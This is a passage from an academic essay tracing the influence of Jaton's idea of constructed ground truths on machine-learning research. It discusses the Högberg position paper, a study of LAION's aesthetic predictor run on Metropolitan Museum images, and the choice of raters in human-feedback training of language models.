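The clearest case of influence is a position paper that Högberg and colleagues presented at a major machine-learning conference in July 2026. They cite four of Jaton's works and bring his idea of ground truths to the people who build the models. Their examples show how long a choice about data can last. In the 1990s, researchers shrank a collection of handwritten digits from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers were weak. Others have since trained thousands of programs that can read only the small version. The makers of a well-known mushroom database classed every species of unknown edibility as "poisonous" and kept no record of which ones they were.

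Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing how models do on each. They also want dataset makers to state the conditions under which their data are reliable. These proposals are more practical than anything in Jaton's conclusion, although they give the work to researchers and not to the public. Högberg and colleagues say throughout that people "construct" ground truths, a word Jaton had avoided in his book's title but had returned to by 2024, in the title of his essay *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*.

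*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, January 2026) reached a similar conclusion but does not cite Jaton, so it is not evidence of the book's influence. The study examined a program that predicts how much people will like a picture, on a scale from 1 to 10. Developers had used the program to select training images for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The founder of LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, had built it from three sets of ratings: one from an English-language photography contest site, one from 294 AI enthusiasts and one from 18 volunteers. He used each set once because this worked best to his "subjective taste".

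Taylor and colleagues ran the program on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high quality. These included 60 Japanese woodblock prints but no Islamic, African or Oceanian art, which Taylor and colleagues connect to the Western tastes of the raters. Those tastes are probably part of the explanation, but a preference for flat pictures must also account for a good deal, because only one of 37,709 European sculptures and decorative objects passed, and no Greek or Roman piece did. Taylor and colleagues did not retrain the program on other people's ratings, which would have tested their explanation directly.

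Taylor and colleagues' method is relevant to Jaton's complaint about critics who work from documents. Working only from public traces, including a ten-minute video they found through an old chat message, they reconstructed how the program was made. Informal documents evidently reveal more than published papers do. But Taylor and colleagues still could not establish why the founder had chosen those three sets, and they say that such work cannot replace being present.

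The same datasets also offer a test of Jaton and Vinck's view that people could not take sides over algorithms without knowing what went into them. LAION's largest collection contained millions of copyrighted images, and Taylor and colleagues report numerous lawsuits against LAION and the company behind Stable Diffusion. This supports the idea that knowing what went into an algorithm gives people grounds to dispute it. But LAION made that information available by publishing its data, without an ethnographer's help.

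### Language models trained with human feedback

Developers often train language models partly on human feedback. People compare several answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developers adjust the first model to score well on those predictions. Högberg and colleagues extend their argument to this practice in one short paragraph, which relies on a 2022 paper by OpenAI researchers, not on Jaton. Those researchers employed about 40 contractors to judge answers from a version of GPT-3, and warned that this group was "clearly not representative" of the people the model would affect. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters needs more discussion.

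Jaton's question about who defined the desired outputs, and how, clearly applies here. His stronger statement to Dickson, that algorithms "can only retrieve things that have already been defined", fits less well. The Group's ground truth contained the correct outline for every photograph in it, but contractors who compare answers supply a standard for preferring one answer to another. A model trained on that standard then produces answers that none of the contractors has seen.
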